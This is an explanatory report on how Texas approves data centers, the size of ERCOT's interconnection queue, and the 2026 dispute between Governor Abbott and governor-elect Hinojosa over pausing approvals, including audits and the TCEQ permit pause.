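# Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa's pledge to halt data center approvals until new state laws pass

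## How Texas approves data centers, and how many are planned

Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won the Texas governorship on 3 November 2026 after promising an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the state Legislature passes "real protections" for residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027. Only Virginia has more working data centers than Texas. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN estimate that a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned for the United States would be built in Texas.

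A data center is a building or campus of computer servers. Older, smaller ones run websites and store files, while the largest new ones run AI models or cloud services and can each use as much electricity as a city. Before the election, Hinojosa told the television station KTAB that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits" for data centers. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) describes a stop lasting until lawmakers meet in January and pass the protections she wants.

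Texas has no specific permit for data centers, so the phrase "any new permits" is imprecise. A developer may need separate permissions from local governments, a utility, the grid operator, the state environmental agency and a water supplier. Some projects need nearly all of these and others only a few, so the reach of a moratorium depends on which permissions it covers.

### One 500 MW project, step by step

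Suppose a developer wants to build a data center campus that draws 500 megawatts (MW), or 500 million watts. In June, The Texas Tribune (2026) equated 1,200 MW with the needs of roughly a third of Houston's households, so 500 MW would cover about one in seven.

A developer first needs land, and local governments have more power to block a project inside city limits than outside them. Cities have zoning powers and can refuse a project that needs rezoning. In February 2026, the council in San Marcos, south of Austin, voted down a $1.5 billion data center after an eight-hour meeting. By late June it had banned data centers citywide, according to The Texas Tribune's *What you need to know about data centers in Texas* (2026). College Station's council unanimously refused to sell a city-owned site for a data center. Outside city limits, a developer who buys private land usually doesn't need a local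 vote to build. County commissioners do vote in public on property tax abatements, but denying one only makes the project more expensive.

Neighbors may not know who is buying land for a data center, because companies sign nondisclosure agreements with local officials and use shell companies in public filings, according to an August guide to tracing projects (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In its *Texas Data Center Policy Guide*, written for people who want to fight a data center, the advocacy group Public Citizen says their biggest difficulty is finding out about a project early enough.

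The utility that owns the local power lines handles the next step. It physically connects the campus and signs the agreement to serve it. Until this year, utilities also did much of the analysis. Developers brought them requests, and the utilities studied whether their equipment could carry the extra load and sent the results to the grid operator. This process stopped working when the requests piled up.

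The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that handles about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. On 18 June 2026, its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), approved a new way for ERCOT to study large requests for electricity. The commission described the change as a response to rapid growth in the number of these requests (*PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*, 2026). ERCOT now studies projects of 75 MW or more together in batches. Officials told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the old project-by-project reviews had become "lengthy and repetitive".

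The 500 MW campus is well over that threshold. Under the version that ERCOT's board sent to the PUC in June, its developer would have to pay $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million, and prove that it owns or leases the site before ERCOT would study the request. ERCOT then works out which new power lines and related equipment the batch requires. It does not check whether Texas will have enough power plants to serve the new customers. It assumes that investors will build the plants in order to sell those customers electricity.

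This process is slow. ERCOT planned to tell applicants in August 2026 how it had classified their projects for the first batch, Batch Zero, and to finish the transmission plan in fall 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Applications for the next batch would open in summer 2027. ERCOT delayed Batch Zero after Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting for a connection, Walton reported in August in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026).

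The PUC affects the developer's progress mostly indirectly, by writing the rules that the utility and ERCOT apply. These rules set how much money a large customer must put down, what it must disclose, and which costs it must bear.

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) regulates data centers' air pollution and muddy runoff. The air pollution comes from diesel backup generators and from any gas-fired power plant on the site. TCEQ can authorize backup generators through a "permit by rule", which covers equipment that meets preset conditions. For gas plants, developers are seeking "standard permits", which also have preset conditions. Neither route requires public input, so neighbors may get their first chance to comment when the plant applies for its federal operating permit. Public Citizen has argued that TCEQ should consider all of a data center's pollution sources in one stricter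 application, with public participation, before construction begins.

Before construction starts, the developer also needs coverage under TCEQ's construction stormwater permit, which deals with sediment and other pollution that rain washes off a building site. This is a general permit, so the agency sets the conditions once for all builders, and the developer files a notice, prepares a pollution prevention plan and follows it. It is the most routine item on the list but also the hardest to avoid, because a large campus has to clear land no matter where it gets its electricity.

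Water approvals are the most fragmented step, and no agency reviews a project's water use as a whole. A developer who wants water from a city utility or a water district negotiates with that supplier. If the developer drills wells, a local groundwater conservation district may have authority over them, though parts of Texas have no such district. Surface water generally belongs to the state, so a developer who wants to draw from a river has to own or lease a water right and deal with TCEQ.

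Water use depends on the cooling system. In a closed loop, the same water circulates for years after one large fill. Google told the Tribune that a fill takes 1.5 to 2 million gallons per building, and the developers of a campus in Abilene put theirs at 8 million gallons for the project. Evaporative cooling is cheaper but needs a steady supply of new water. The project that San Marcos rejected would have consumed more than 25 million gallons a year. Texas does not require closed loops, and it has had trouble finding out what operators use. The PUC sent data centers and cryptocurrency miners a water survey due in late May, with no fine for ignoring it, and fewer than a third of the companies replied.

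### Projects that can skip the grid steps

ERCOT's territory does not include El Paso, where Meta has a data center project, or parts of the Panhandle and East Texas. Those areas are on grids that extend into other states. A developer there still needs a utility, a site, water and TCEQ permits, but ERCOT does not study the request to connect, and an order that stopped ERCOT from connecting new data centers would not affect the project.

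Other developers plan to generate their own electricity and stay off the grid. A 500 MW campus that did this would not need the ERCOT study, but its air permit would matter far more because the developer would be building a sizable gas plant. A project that combines grid power with its own gas generation needs both the grid connection and the air permit. One example is the Abilene campus, part of the Stargate program that OpenAI is building with partners, which would use grid power, on-site gas and batteries to reach 1,200 MW. On-site gas plants are also part of two much larger proposals. Former governor Rick Perry's company Fermi America plans a campus outside Amarillo that could need up to 11,000 MW, and a project in Pecos County could use more than 5,000 MW.

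A developer can also avoid the batch studies by keeping a data center below 75 MW, though its utility still has to connect it.

So a halt confined to grid connections would not cover off-grid projects or those outside ERCOT, and it might lead more developers to use gas. A halt on TCEQ permits would cover most of those projects, because they also need air permits and stormwater coverage. It would do less to stop a project that already had its permits and was only waiting for power.

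### Who pays for the power lines, and who cuts back first

New transmission lines are expensive, and Texas customers share much of the cost through their bills. The Tribune reported in June that households pay more of that cost than industrial customers do. If a utility builds lines for a data center that never opens, other customers can end up paying for them.

The main statute is Senate Bill 6, which the Legislature passed in 2025. It requires the PUC to write connection standards for very large electricity users. A House version of the bill directs the commission to ensure that such a customer helps pay the utility's cost of connecting it. Senate Bill 6 also lets ERCOT direct large data centers with backup power to draw less from the grid when supply runs short. The order in which people lose power matters to Texans because ERCOT cut off millions of them during a winter storm in 2021.

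The statute has little effect until the regulator sets the numbers, which has been slow. On 12 March 2026 the PUC voted to publish draft connection standards for new users of 75 MW or more. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes substantial financial obligations meant to reduce the risk of stranded lines. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, if a project withdrew or missed its milestones, the utility would deduct its costs from the developer's deposit and the developer would get back only 20 percent of the remainder. If the imaginary developer posted $25 million and withdrew after the utility had spent $5 million, it would recover $4 million. To get all of its remaining security back, a developer would have to run at its contracted peak for five years.

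Abbott pressed the regulators on 10 June to make data centers pay for the infrastructure they need. The PUC responded on 17 July, and a week later *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) listed a set of measures. Data centers are to pay for the transmission lines that utilities build to serve them, and to contribute toward lower household bills. New data centers must cut their power use quickly when ERCOT tells them to. The list also includes a screening process for new connections and rules to keep large data centers from diverting existing power plants' output from the grid.

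Some of these were new rules, but it was premature for news coverage to describe all of them that way. FOX 26 Houston's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act* (2026), for instance, told readers that data centers coming to Texas now faced a more rigorous process. The governor's release describes actions "taken and underway", and Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers* separates what the commission had done from the rules it was still writing and the changes that only lawmakers could make. The work on payment was unfinished in July, when an ERCOT status table (2026) listed the connection standards under Senate Bill 6 as still in progress, with an August target. ERCOT had not started putting any resulting cost-recovery mechanism into effect.

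In August the state approved technical standards for data centers that abruptly disconnect from the grid, which can destabilize it, and ERCOT gained the ability to disconnect facilities that do not meet them. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* quotes Katie Coleman, a lawyer for a group of large industrial power users, calling the rules a "dangerous precedent". The standards do not apply to the group's members, but Coleman said the group would plan to sue if ERCOT tried to impose similar substantive requirements on gas export terminals or chip factories.

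### Why counties have so little power

Nearly half of the data centers planned in Texas would be on unincorporated land, which has a county government but no city government, compared with 12 percent of existing ones. Experts told the Tribune that developers increasingly choose such places because it is easier to build there. Texas counties generally have no zoning authority, and several found in 2026 that they had few alternatives to it.

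In Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, one developer has proposed three projects that together could use as much electricity as 3 million homes. When the county's commissioners considered a moratorium on data centers, Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator from the Houston area, wrote to the attorney general arguing that they had no right to pass one. The commissioners rejected the moratorium. Hill County, north of Waco, passed a one-year moratorium on new data center construction in May 2026. A developer sued for $100 million, and by early June the county had revoked the moratorium. Other counties that had been considering moratoriums dropped the idea.

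House Bill 2559, passed in 2025, tightened the conditions under which a city may adopt a development moratorium but gave counties no equivalent power to adopt one. In the same session, Cody Vasut, a Republican representative from Brazoria County, filed a bill to let counties regulate large developments that affect health, safety or noise, but it never reached the House floor.

In March, commissioners in Vasut's home county were about to refuse a tax abatement for a proposed 620 MW data center with its own gas plant. Matt Sebesta, the Republican who heads the county government, warned a room of angry residents that counties had virtually no other tools. He told The Texas Tribune that residents should take their complaints to state legislators, "because they don't trust us to make those decisions".

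Bettencourt wants to keep it that way, arguing that the state should set the rules and that nothing would get built if 254 counties and about a thousand cities each gave a different answer. That worry is reasonable for the grid, which they all share, but noise and well water are local matters. For now, a rural resident who wants to stop a project can only appeal to the state government, which helps explain how data centers became an issue in the governor's race.

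### How many data centers, and how much power

Texas does not count its data centers, so every total comes from private databases, and the totals differ. In April 2026 the Pew Research Center published February figures from one such database, Data Center Map. Telecompetitor's *Data centers growing, especially in rural areas* breaks those figures down by state. Virginia had 398 operating data centers and 287 planned, while Texas had 296 operating and 466 in total, which leaves 170 planned. By June, the Tribune had counted 335 existing data centers in Texas and at least 248 planned by combining Data Center Map with a second database and adding sites its reporters had found.

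Texas is a clear second by number of sites. Pew counted more than 1,500 planned data centers nationally, so Texas's 170 are about 11 percent, far below the quarter that CNN reported. The difference is probably due to the size of the Texas projects. Among facilities with power figures available to the Tribune, the average planned data center would have five times the capacity of the average existing one, and Texas has some of the largest proposals anywhere. The real estate firm JLL thinks the state could overtake Virginia as the world's largest data center market by 2030. CBS News reported that data centers in Texas were expected to reach 30 percent of total US demand by 2028, presumably meaning demand from data centers.

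The numbers are far bigger in the interconnection queue, the list of projects asking ERCOT for a connection. ERCOT received 24 requests from large users in one year and then 519 over the next two years. Requested power totaled about 439 gigawatts (GW, each equal to 1,000 MW) in May 2026 and 466 GW in June. In a letter of 3 August, the Office of the Texas Governor put the total at about 474 GW and said about 90 percent of the new requests were for data centers.

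Data centers' 90 percent share of the 474 GW queue is roughly 427 GW, or some 850 campuses like the imaginary one. Before this summer, the record demand on ERCOT's grid was 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. On 22 July 2026 demand reached 91,134 MW, a preliminary figure from ERCOT (2026) that matches the 91.1 GW in the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). The power requested for data centers in the queue is therefore about 4.7 times the highest demand the whole grid has ever met.

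ERCOT does not expect Texas to build all of that. *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (Cobler, 2026) reported in June that ERCOT's forecasts implied the state would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years, and that ERCOT said the forecasts were wrong because so many data centers had requested connections prematurely. Some applicants are speculators who try to secure a place on the grid and hope to lease the project to a technology company later, though even a company that has signed a lease can pull out.

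The lists of planned sites support the same conclusion. If the 248 projects that the Tribune found accounted for all 427 GW, they would average 1.7 GW each, more than the 1.2 GW capacity of the largest existing data center in its analysis. The databases miss projects that developers have kept quiet, which can explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

The new entry requirements should shrink the queue. In early June, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said that projects totaling about 100 GW would qualify for the first batch, less than a quarter of the total at the time. That is still more than the grid's record demand, and most of the power plants these projects would need do not exist. The consultancy Ascend Analytics estimates that more than 80 percent of the new large users seeking a connection will not have matching generation online by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas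 hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*).

Forecasts of actual demand are much lower than the queue. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) forecasts a peak of 120 GW in 2030, compared with ERCOT's long-term forecast of 154 GW by 2035. Ascend's figure is about 29 GW above this summer's record. If data centers accounted for all of that growth, it would equal around 7 percent of what they have requested. The true share could be somewhat higher, because a data center that runs its own generators or cuts back during the busiest hours adds little to the peak. Even so, an increase of 29 GW would raise the grid's record peak by nearly a third.

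## From courting data centers to pausing them, November 2025 to October 2026

Abbott was still recruiting data centers in November 2025. On the 14th, he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in Midlothian, south of Dallas, that the company would put $40 billion into cloud and AI infrastructure in Texas, its largest investment in any state. The Texas Tribune reported that Google had picked rural sites, one in Armstrong County in the Panhandle and two in Haskell County in West Texas. "Texas is the epicenter of AI development," Abbott said, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott, Google Announce $40 Billion Investment In Texas* (2025). Hinojosa's campaign quoted the word "epicenter" back at him for months.

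The state had been subsidizing such projects for over a decade. Lawmakers first exempted qualifying data centers from sales tax in 2013 and added a category for larger ones in 2015, during Abbott's first term. In April 2026 the Tribune reported that the exemption would cost the state $3.2 billion over two years.

### Rural counties push back

Republicans worried about opposition from rural counties, which have historically voted for them and where developers increasingly wanted to build. In February, Helen Kerwin, a Republican state representative, called for full impact studies before any development and said that "our water and our power are not negotiable", according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. Hood County's commissioners rejected a moratorium twice that month.

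Hill County went further in May, when its commissioners passed a one-year moratorium that they later revoked after a developer sued. Several developers had approached the county within a few weeks, and residents testified against them for hours before the vote. One commissioner, Jim Holcomb, said Texas had little regulation or enforcement, and that developers were "coming faster than we can keep up with". Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) contrasted the vote with efforts by Abbott and state lawmakers to make Texas a leader in the data center boom.

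County officials also blamed state legislators. In June, Keith Wright, who heads the government of Angelina County in East Texas, told residents upset about a project near Lufkin that the county had no authority to stop it. State legislators "have consciously limited what we can do", Wright said, "and they've done it on purpose." Republicans controlled both the Legislature and the governor's office, so such complaints were about Abbott's own party. By August Abbott had lost support in rural areas over both data centers and high-voltage power lines, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*.

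### The June letter and "Nice try"

Abbott changed course on 10 June 2026 in a letter to Thomas Gleeson, the chairman of the PUC, and Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive. He told the PUC to make data centers pay for all of their electric infrastructure and to ensure that connecting them would reduce household electricity bills (Abbott, 2026). The second requirement goes further than the first, because a data center that covers only its own costs leaves other customers' bills unchanged. To lower those bills, it would have to contribute something extra. Abbott also told the PUC and ERCOT to review their existing powers and report by 17 July on what else they could do, and he gave the PUC until 31 July to begin reducing what households pay for transmission.

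The rest of the letter was about the 2027 legislative session. Abbott pledged to work with lawmakers to:

- write the PUC's cost rules into law;
- make data centers add to the state's electric capacity as well as its demand;
- require water-efficient cooling, such as closed loops, in all new data centers;
- make large data centers report their electricity and water use every year;
- repeal the sales tax exemption and other "outdated or unnecessary incentives";
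- require setbacks, noise reduction and similar measures to protect neighbors.

His office's announcement that day was a little softer on the tax break. The letter promised to "repeal" the sales tax exemption, but *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) referred to legislation to "phase out outdated tax incentives".

The letter did not delay any projects. Its requirements would bind developers only after the PUC wrote rules or the Legislature, which was not due to meet until January, passed laws. But it was a large change for a governor who had spent the previous months praising the industry, and The Texas Tribune (2026) called it a "striking call for industry regulation". Kerwin applauded it, as did Wayne Christian, a Republican on the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas. Christian liked it because it was not a ban,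 and he rejected "government overreach or fear-driven bans" in the commission's *Wayne Christian Backs Abbott's Data Center Measures to Protect Texans, Grid Reliability* (2026).

E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown* reported that other governors who favored data centers, including Spencer Cox of Utah, had also tempered their messages in recent weeks. It noted that Abbott faced reelection in less than five months. The political scientist Cal Jillson told FOX 4 that Abbott was mainly protecting weaker Republicans lower on the ballot, since the governor had $130 million and was "gonna win easily". That forecast was wrong, but it shows how safe Abbott looked in June.

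Hinojosa answered with a campaign statement, *Hinojosa on Abbott's Data Center Reversal*, that began "Nice try." She said companies were coming to Texas because Abbott had "helped create" the country's most generous tax giveaway to data centers, and that he was backtracking because she had been touring the state with the message that data centers should pay for themselves. "No one believes that the arsonist is going to put out the fire," she added. Her criticism of Abbott over the tax break is partly fair. The exemption is older than his governorship, but lawmakers created the category for larger projects during his first term.

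At this stage the candidates disagreed more about Abbott's credibility than about policy. Both said data centers should cover their own costs and objected to the tax break. Hinojosa's "Nice try" statement did not mention a moratorium.

### Hinojosa's call for a moratorium, 23 July

Three other Democratic nominees backed a moratorium on data center development before Hinojosa did, in mid-July: Vikki Goodwin for lieutenant governor, Sarah Eckhardt for comptroller and Clayton Tucker for agriculture commissioner. On 22 July James Talarico, the nominee for U.S. Senate, proposed tighter regulation instead of a moratorium. The Texas Tribune found that his plan had much in common with Abbott's, including repeal of the sales tax exemption and a requirement for closed-loop cooling.

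Hinojosa held a virtual news conference the next day, after a weekend campaigning in Amarillo and Lubbock. She asked Abbott to issue an emergency executive order imposing a moratorium on data centers until lawmakers met. The next regular session would begin in January 2027, but she pointed out that Abbott, as governor, could call a special session at once. "Greg Abbott talks a big game about what he will do after the election," Hinojosa said. "The thing is, he has the power to do it today."

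Her six priorities for that session were union labor on data center construction, a local say in whether and how projects are built, an end to nondisclosure agreements, proof that households would not pay more for electricity or water, no more subsidies, and water contracts that lapse if they threaten a community's supply.

*Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, a release from Gina Hinojosa's campaign, cites no statute or constitutional provision that would let a governor stop data centers by executive order. It is also unclear about when the moratorium would end. In one passage, it would last "until the legislature meets to give Texans a seat at the table", and in another, "until a legislative session that puts Texans first". Lawmakers can meet for months without passing anything, or pass something a governor dislikes, so a moratorium that ends when they convene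 could be much shorter than one that ends when they have done what she wants.

Residents of Granbury, Lubbock and El Paso joined the call and spoke about data centers and cryptocurrency mines near their homes. Cheryl Shadden, a nurse practitioner who lives across from a data center in Granbury, southwest of Fort Worth, described constant noise and said data centers were taking 2.5 million gallons of water a day from the Brazos River and Lake Granbury. The campaign's release gives no source for that figure. It would be about 900 million gallons a year, some 36 times what the project San Marcos rejected would have used. Tom Weeks, also from Granbury, was angrier about the tax breaks and asked, "Since when do billionaires deserve charity?"

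Shortly before Hinojosa spoke, Abbott's office announced that a company called Diode had withdrawn a data center project near Cedar Creek Lake in East Texas "after not meeting Gov. Abbott's standards". Abbott said he expected other developers who refused to meet the standards to withdraw too. But most of what he had proposed in June was not yet law, and neither was the ban on data centers in "rural neighborhoods" that he had called for by late July. Diode may have withdrawn under pressure from the governor, but the announcement does not identify any rule that would have stopped the project.

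On 24 July, the day after Hinojosa's news conference, Abbott published the response he had requested from the PUC and ERCOT in June. The regulators described their own measures and asked for new laws clarifying their power to impose reliability requirements and requiring data centers to register with them. They also wanted the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act to cover large data centers so that, as the Office of the Texas Governor put it, "foreign actors cannot use them to threaten the Texas grid".

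Senior Republicans were also applying pressure. On 31 July, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and state senator Charles Schwertner called on the PUC to reject applications for $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines, which could supply data centers as well as oil and gas operations. Abbott acted the following Monday.

### The August directive

On 3 August Abbott wrote to Gleeson and Vegas again, this time telling them to carry out a "comprehensive verification and audit" of all data centers in ERCOT's interconnection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward". Texas must refuse a grid connection to any project that fails to comply.

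His stated reason in the letter was that regulators could not make informed decisions because some data centers had not answered the PUC's survey of their water and power use. Accounts of the response rate differ, but all are low. PUC staff said they had notified 377 companies and received 28 responses, about 7 percent, according to The Texas Tribune. Brad Buckley, a Republican on the House Natural Resources Committee, called participation "pretty pathetic" at a hearing in June. The Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, told the same committee that only 17 percent of data centers had answered its own survey. That survey was mandatory, and ignoring it can be a Class C misdemeanor, the lowest grade of criminal offense in Texas.

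The audit was supposed to get the missing answers by making them a condition of a grid connection. Each project had to disclose:

- the state and local tax breaks, grants and other public money it received or expected;
- its annual and peak electricity use, and any power generation it was building or buying;
- its annual and peak water use, where the water would come from, and how it would cool its servers;
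- what it was doing about noise, light, traffic, setbacks and emergency response;
- who owned and controlled it.

These are demands for information. In the letter, the governor's office set no limit on water use, no minimum share of power that a project must generate for itself, and no maximum tax break. A company could in principle report that it would rely on city water, grid power and a large tax abatement, and still comply with everything on the list. Projects also had to meet the "requirements set forth by the PUC and ERCOT", so how hard the audit would be to pass depended on whether those regulators added thresholds of their own.

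It had no deadline either. Webb said the PUC might have to pass new rules to compel answers, which would take even longer.

#### What happened to Batch Zero

ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero the same day. It had planned to tell developers on 7 August whether their projects qualified, and by spring 2027 how much power each could have. ERCOT canceled the August notices and said it would ask the PUC on 20 August for a "good-cause exception", permission to depart from the commission's rules, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban*.

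The delay mattered to developers because projects in the first batch, Batch Zero, could get most of the power available on the grid until 2032. Those in later batches might wait years for new transmission lines. Officials estimated that as much as 200 GW of projects could qualify for Batch Zero, twice the figure Vegas had given in June, and that 65 GW of this was most likely to be built by 2032. Large developers could probably afford to wait out an audit, but some small ones were asking within a day whether they could still get their deposits back.

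People outside the agencies could not tell whether the order covered only the Batch Zero projects or all of the more than 1,800 in the queue. It was also unclear whether a project that passed its audit could proceed at once or had to wait until every other audit was finished. The PUC did not answer the Tribune's questions about scope. Jones Day considered these points unsettled, while Foley & Lardner told clients in *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* that the directive applied to every data center in the queue, regardless of its size or whether it was for AI, cloud storage or cryptocurrency. Abbott's wording, "all data centers advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process", fits Foley & Lardner's reading better, although which projects were "advancing" is open to argument.

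#### Which projects the directive missed

The August pause worked through ERCOT, so it did not cover projects that do not need ERCOT. Foley & Lardner thought it might not apply in the roughly 50 of the state's 254 counties that are outside the ERCOT region, or to projects that would run entirely on their own generators. Linklaters noted that it also did not affect data centers that were already operating.

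It also did not affect other approvals. TCEQ could still issue air permits and stormwater coverage, cities could still rezone land, and developers waiting in the queue could keep preparing their sites. "Permits are still being issued. Land is still being cleared," said Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of Public Citizen.

The press release that accompanied the letter, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), suggested something broader in its subheading, "Audit Must Be Completed Before Any Data Center Project Moves Forward". But a campus in El Paso, or one with its own gas plant, did not have to wait for the audit. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had signed an executive order in July that stopped construction of the largest new data centers statewide for a year. Abbott's directive covered smaller projects that Hochul's order did not,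 but it controlled only one step in the process.

### The September order

Abbott closed much of that gap on 21 September. In a letter to Kelly Keel, TCEQ's executive director, he ordered the agency to issue "no permits sought by data center projects" until the projects had completed two audits, ERCOT's and one by the Texas Water Development Board (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). He said TCEQ would have to consider the audits' findings when it decided on permits, and so could not decide before it had them.

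This applied to the projects that the August directive had missed, since they too need air permits or stormwater coverage. Beyond TCEQ, the letter barred every other state agency from moving ahead with "regulatory approvals related to data centers" until the state had the audit information. Cities and counties are not state agencies, so they could presumably continue with their own approvals.

The ERCOT audit covered data centers in ERCOT's interconnection process, which does not include off-grid projects. If TCEQ could not issue a permit until a project completed both audits, it was unclear how an off-grid project could qualify unless ERCOT widened its audit or TCEQ made an exception.

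On paper, Abbott had now come close to what Hinojosa had demanded in July. State approvals for new data centers, on or off the grid, were supposed to stop. The main remaining difference was that Abbott's pause would end when agencies had finished collecting information, while hers would last until the Legislature had met and, in the stronger version of her demand, passed protections.

### The permits that kept coming

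A month later, on 19 October, two watchdog groups reported that TCEQ had not stopped permitting data centers. From the agency's own records, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that studies the environmental effects of industrial development, counted 35 permitting actions for data center projects since Abbott's order, many of them connected with gas plants that would power the sites. Baddour (2026) broke down the 35 actions in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. TCEQ had fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three.

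Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not to processing them. "No permits have been approved," he said, and TCEQ would take no "proactive actions" to approve any. That distinction is reasonable for 14 of the actions and probably for the three notices, because assigning an engineer or publishing a notice does not let anyone build. But the 11 stormwater actions were approvals of coverage that Gault (2026), in *Portal Texas Used to ‘Rubber Stamp’ Data Centers Down*, described as a key and sometimes final step before construction.

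TCEQ's interim executive director, Steven Schar, gave a third account in a letter to Abbott, also dated 19 October. He said that staff were screening pending applications and had paused every one subject to the order. That sounds like a pause on processing as well, which is more than Mahaleris had said the order required. But Schar described a narrower set of permits, those for construction or infrastructure "directly supporting data centers", whereas Abbott's instructions covered "all permits related to data center projects", according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*.

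The stormwater approvals were automatic. Builders file a notice of intent through an online system called STEERS, the State of Texas Environmental Electronic Reporting System, which approves it without requiring anyone at TCEQ to read it or check whether it is for a data center. This may be what Mahaleris meant by "proactive". It also means Abbott's order had no effect on these permits until someone changed the software or turned it off. Sam Law of FracTracker said STEERS kept issuing approvals even as the groups published their findings, including approvals for OpenAI and Amazon that Monday and Tuesday.

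On 20 October, TCEQ spokesman Ryan Vise said the agency had suspended the stormwater permits that Public Citizen had identified. *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that by the next day the agency had shut down STEERS and was requiring paper applications so that staff could check each one for a connection to a data center. Companies use STEERS for many kinds of air and water permits and for reporting on their operations, so the shutdown affected businesses unrelated to data centers.

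Gault found 17 stormwater construction permits for data center projects that TCEQ's registry now listed as "suspended" instead of "active". That is more than the 11 in the watchdogs' joint count and the "at least six" in Public Citizen's own summary, most likely because the agency's search found more permits, including some issued after the groups had finished counting. Law worried that the suspensions might not stop the work. Contractors were used to automatic approval, and some might keep building without knowing their permits were suspended.

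Larned (2026) reported in *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* that TCEQ had suspended all stormwater notices related to data centers, but that its certifications of air emissions and its pollution notices for supporting structures appeared unchanged. The permit pause ended in November, when TCEQ resumed its reviews, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

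### Firm standards or "all hat and no cattle"

Abbott's office presented the June, August and September letters as steps toward permanent rules. According to Industrial Info Resources, Abbott wanted data centers to reuse their own water, reduce Texans' electricity costs, leave residential neighborhoods undisturbed and pay their own way without outdated tax incentives. The audits would collect the facts, regulators would turn away companies that would not cooperate, and the Legislature would write the protections into law in 2027. In August, his campaign said the goal was to lower costs for Texans "while ensuring data centers pay their own way".

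There is evidence for this reading. ERCOT stopped Batch Zero, at a real cost to developers, and Abbott had committed in writing to repealing a tax break worth billions to the industry. He also kept extending his orders. For instance, he told the state's water agency to penalize data centers that failed to report their water use, although the Tribune found that existing law allowed only light penalties.

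In her campaign's statement *Hinojosa on Abbott’s Data Center Political Theater*, Hinojosa called the August directive "another strongly worded letter" and said the pause "could be for one day". She repeated that Abbott could impose a moratorium immediately, this time until the Legislature met "to put in place real protections". The text of the directive did allow a pause that short. Neither the August letter nor the September one set a minimum, and both pauses would end when the agencies finished their audits, whatever the audits found. Her own moratorium would also have been temporary, but its end depended on the Legislature, so Abbott could not have declared it over on his own.

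Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, was one of the harshest critics. He had already dismissed Abbott's statements in July as "a dog and pony show" to take the heat off before the election, the San Antonio Current reported. In August he welcomed the extra scrutiny but called the directive vague and "all hat and no cattle", a Texas expression for big talk and little action. He wrote that "Texans need laws with teeth" and joined the calls for a special session.

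Public Citizen also wanted a special session. In written testimony of 19 August for the House State Affairs Committee, Public Citizen (2026) said that Texas had no moratorium on data centers and that nothing Abbott had said or done "amounts to real change". News organizations, including the Tribune, had been calling the August directive a "moratorium". The group had a point, because an order that halts one approval for some projects is much weaker than the word suggests. The word fit the September order better, at least as written. After the October discoveries, Law argued for "a real moratorium backed by legislation", according to *Texas environmental agency shuts down online permit filing system* (2026), The Gilmer Mirror's reprint of the Tribune's report.

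Some people who worked with the industry also doubted that the pause would lead to much. Landon Lill, a lawyer at Baker Botts with data center clients, told Webb that Abbott was in "a pretty hard spot" and probably felt he had to do something. Lill said the cynical view was that elected officials were only slowing things down slightly to get reelected. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers also questioned how much the audit would curb growth.

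A Texas governor decides whether to call a special session. Miller, Public Citizen and the advocacy group Environment Texas all asked for one in August. Arushi Sharma Frank, an investor, also wanted one, to learn the new rules sooner. Abbott's June letter had promised legislation only in the "next session".

### What data center donors gave Abbott

Hinojosa said Abbott was cautious because he did not want to upset his donors. "He's taken millions from data center CEOs," she said on 3 August. In July her campaign had circulated a Houston Chronicle report on major Abbott donors who were profiting from the data center boom, in *Top Abbott Donors Cash In On The Data Center Boom* (2026).

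The Texas Tribune made the fullest count and found that Abbott had received $9 million from donors with data center ties. About $4.9 million came from donors who develop, own or operate data centers, and the rest came from people and groups with indirect financial ties to the industry, according to its *Data Centers in Texas*. The $4.9 million figure is the better one for judging Hinojosa's claim, and it supports "millions", though some of those donors may not be chief executives.

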